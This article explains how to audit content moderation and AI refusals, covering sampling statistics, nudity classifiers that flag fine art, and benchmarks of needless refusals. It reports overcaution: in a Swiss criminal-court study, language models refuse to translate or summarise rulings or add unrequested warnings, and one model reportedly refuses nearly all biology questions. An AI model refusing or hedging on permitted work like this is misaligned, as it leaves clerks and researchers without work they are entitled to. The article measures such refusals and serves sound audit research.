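A random sample describes the traffic as it really is, but it may contain very few violations. Human labellers found them in 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*. At that rate, 1,000 posts contain 27 violations. If a filter catches 18 of the 27, its measured recall is 0.67, with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 27) ≈ 0.18

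The true recall could be from about 49% to 84%. To reduce the margin of error to 5 percentage points, the auditor would need about 340 violations, and would have to review about 12,600 random posts to find them.

Posts near the boundary are a much richer source. Of the benchmark's 1,000 unlabelled posts that most resembled moderated ones, 346 were violations, which is enough for a margin of 5 points. But the result applies only to posts of that kind. To estimate recall on all traffic, the auditor has to sample the other posts too, and count each reviewed post as many times as the number of posts it represents. The following hypothetical platform has 100,000 posts:

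| | Near the boundary | All other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on the platform | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Posts reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Posts that each reviewed post represents | 10 | 190 |
| Violations found | 200 | 5 |
| Violations the filter had caught | 120 | 4 |

Without weights, 20.5% of posts appear to be violations, and the filter appears to catch 60% of them. With weights, there are 200 × 10 + 5 × 190 = 2,950 violations, or about 3% of posts. The filter catches 120 × 10 + 4 × 190 = 1,960 of them, or 66%. But reweighting makes a few posts very influential. If the filter had missed one more of the five violations in the right-hand column, the 66% estimate would drop to 60%.

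*What to Edit Next* (2026) used this method to check a model that looks for suggested image edits that don't fit the image. Experts reviewed all 435 suggestions the model had flagged and a sample of 841 it had cleared. Each suggestion in the sample represented about twenty others.

Pinterest takes a similar sample every day, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Posts with many views or high risk scores are more likely to be selected, and the calculation corrects for that. Every post has some chance of selection, so the estimate does not depend on the risk scores being right.

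The correction does not remove labelling mistakes. Suppose a share θ of views goes to violating content. If the labeller catches a share r of the violations and wrongly flags a share f of everything else, the measured rate is

rθ + f(1 − θ)

With θ = 0.1%, r = 90% and f = 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true one. Dobi and colleagues report that experts who checked false positives usually found borderline material. The measured rate of a rare violation can therefore depend heavily on how the labeller treats borderline items, even if those items are a tiny part of the traffic.

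### Checking from the outside

Outsiders have less data for an audit, because they often cannot see what a platform has removed. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tried to estimate recall for several Reddit communities, but the records of removed comments were incomplete. It could calculate only an upper bound, by assuming every removal was correct.

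Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, propose comparing a platform's published target with its own records. For example, if a platform says that at least 95% of its 100,000 removals were correct, at most 5,000 can have been wrong. If its reviewers later reversed 7,000 of the removals, either the claim is false or at least 2,000 of the reversals were mistakes. A low number of reversals doesn't confirm the claim, since it may just mean that few people appealed. The three work at Meta and have not yet tried the idea on real data.

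### Nudes in art

A filter can have a low average error rate and still block most of one kind of legitimate content. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tests three publicly available nudity classifiers for this problem. It uses three sets of images: 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored, provided by an artists' rights group; 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt; and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The table shows the share of each set that the classifiers labeled unsafe.

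| Classifier | Censored art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector blocked the least art, but it missed more than a quarter of the pornography. It apparently let through more nudity in general and was no better at recognising art. The figures for censored art are not real-world error rates, because every work in that set had already got an artist into trouble. Riccio and colleagues also assumed that all the art should pass, which a platform for children might dispute.

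Two of the classifiers blocked female nudes significantly more often than male ones. All three blocked 11 of the 53 WikiArt nudes by Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. This is unequal treatment only if the two painters' works are alike in the ways that matter, and someone has to decide which ways matter.

Riccio and colleagues then trained the classifiers further on WikiArt nudes and pornography. Afterward, all three correctly classified more than 95% of new images from those two sources. But each passed only about 60% of the censored art, which for Private Detector was a drop from 78.5%. An auditor who tested only images from the two training sources would have reported an improvement.

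A different model, which compared each image with phrases such as "fine art nudity" and "porn", let through 84.7% of the censored art and caught 82.8% of the pornography. The pornography it missed mostly showed women in refined poses and lighting, so the model may have been responding to style.

These classifiers are old and look only at the image. Later tests cover more material. *SingGuard* has nearly 30,000 images that are sensitive but harmless. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* found Bluesky's "nudity" label on fine-art photographs and life drawings as well as casual selfies. Those labels are correct under Bluesky's definition, but a user who hides everything with that label won't see the life drawings either.

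### Rulings from a criminal court

Clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use AI models to translate and summarise rulings, some of which describe sexual violence in detail. If the model refuses, the effect on the clerk is the same as if a filter had blocked the answer. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, built a test from this work:

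1. They collected more than 15,000 criminal rulings and kept paragraphs of over 1,000 characters that contained a word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms. This left 648 extracts.
2. Three language models compared pairs of extracts and said which described the more severe harm. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and its answer counted only if it was the same both times.
3. A statistical model gave each extract a severity s, such that extract i beats extract j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). The researchers kept the 100 most severe extracts.
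4. They translated these into the missing languages among German, French, Italian and English, and wrote requests to translate or summarise them, 5,200 in all.

The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.73 on a measure that compares the order of pairs. On average, any two models put about 86% of pairs in the same order, so they ranked severity similarly without a strict definition of it. The researchers selected extracts by severity because a test made of requests that certain models refuse would be unfair to similar models. Refusals still played some part in the selection, because the researchers justified stopping at 100 extracts by showing that refusals and warnings were rare further down the list.

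They ran each request three times. The table shows how often the models refused, or did the task but added a warning about the content.

| Model | Refused summary | Refused translation | Warning on summary | Warning on translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
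| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

An auditor who counted only refusals would have found almost nothing wrong with Gemma, although it added a warning to a quarter of its translations. Most users might welcome such a warning, but a court needs a faithful translation.

The models also treated like cases differently. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of those into German. Llama and GPT-OSS refused more often when the instruction was in the ruling's language rather than the translation's. About 27% of the variation in responses was random, so an audit needs to repeat each request.

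In a smaller test, telling Llama in one sentence that it was an assistant at the court halved its refusals. A longer instruction that expressly allowed disturbing content mainly reduced the warnings and had only a moderate effect on refusals. These rates are for the hardest extracts, and the court's ordinary work would produce far fewer refusals.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Tests for needless refusals began with XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, and OR-Bench, which has more than 80,000 generated ones. Current models refuse few of these requests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran tests of this kind on six commercial models in August 2026 and found the classic ones close to saturated. Wuhrmann and colleagues describe XSTest as largely solved, although models still refuse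 some requests in a harder part of OR-Bench.

A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on such a test, so auditors also need harmful requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research, includes 15 requests that a model should refuse at least 95% of the time. With so few, a model that always answers just one of them falls short, at 93%. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, giving more weight to the refusals. The index includes a version of OR-Bench but leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgment, such as bias and manipulation. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles a category like Stewart's.

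Results can also differ greatly between subjects. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reports that its Fable 5 model very rarely refuses harmless requests in areas such as user wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found at the model's launch that it refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Another tester found that an older model had to step in on only about 8% of a broader set of tasks, but a biologist would learn little from that average about how often the model refuses biology questions.

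### Images that auditors may not make

For some categories, the law restricts the audit. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examines the law on intimate images made or shared without consent and on child sexual abuse material. American courts apply the *Miller* test to wholly synthetic images of children, and Mai and colleagues point out that obscenity under this test is a judgment about context, so it cannot be determined from the image alone. The verdict can change with the community and with the work that contains the image. A panel can predict how a jury would judge an image, but it does not settle whether the image is legally obscene.

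The obvious way to test an image generator's safeguards is to request a forbidden image, but if the safeguards fail, the auditor may have created an illegal image. American law has no exemption for such tests. In England and Wales, Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorise approved organisations to carry them out, but the scheme is not yet operating.

Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as adult nudity or harmless pictures of children in place of abuse images, and consenting adults in place of victims. A safeguard that works on the substitutes may fail on the real material, for instance because a model represents the two differently. Mai and colleagues want researchers to find out when results from substitutes also hold for real material, and authorised organisations to repeat the tests on real material once Section 111 allows it.
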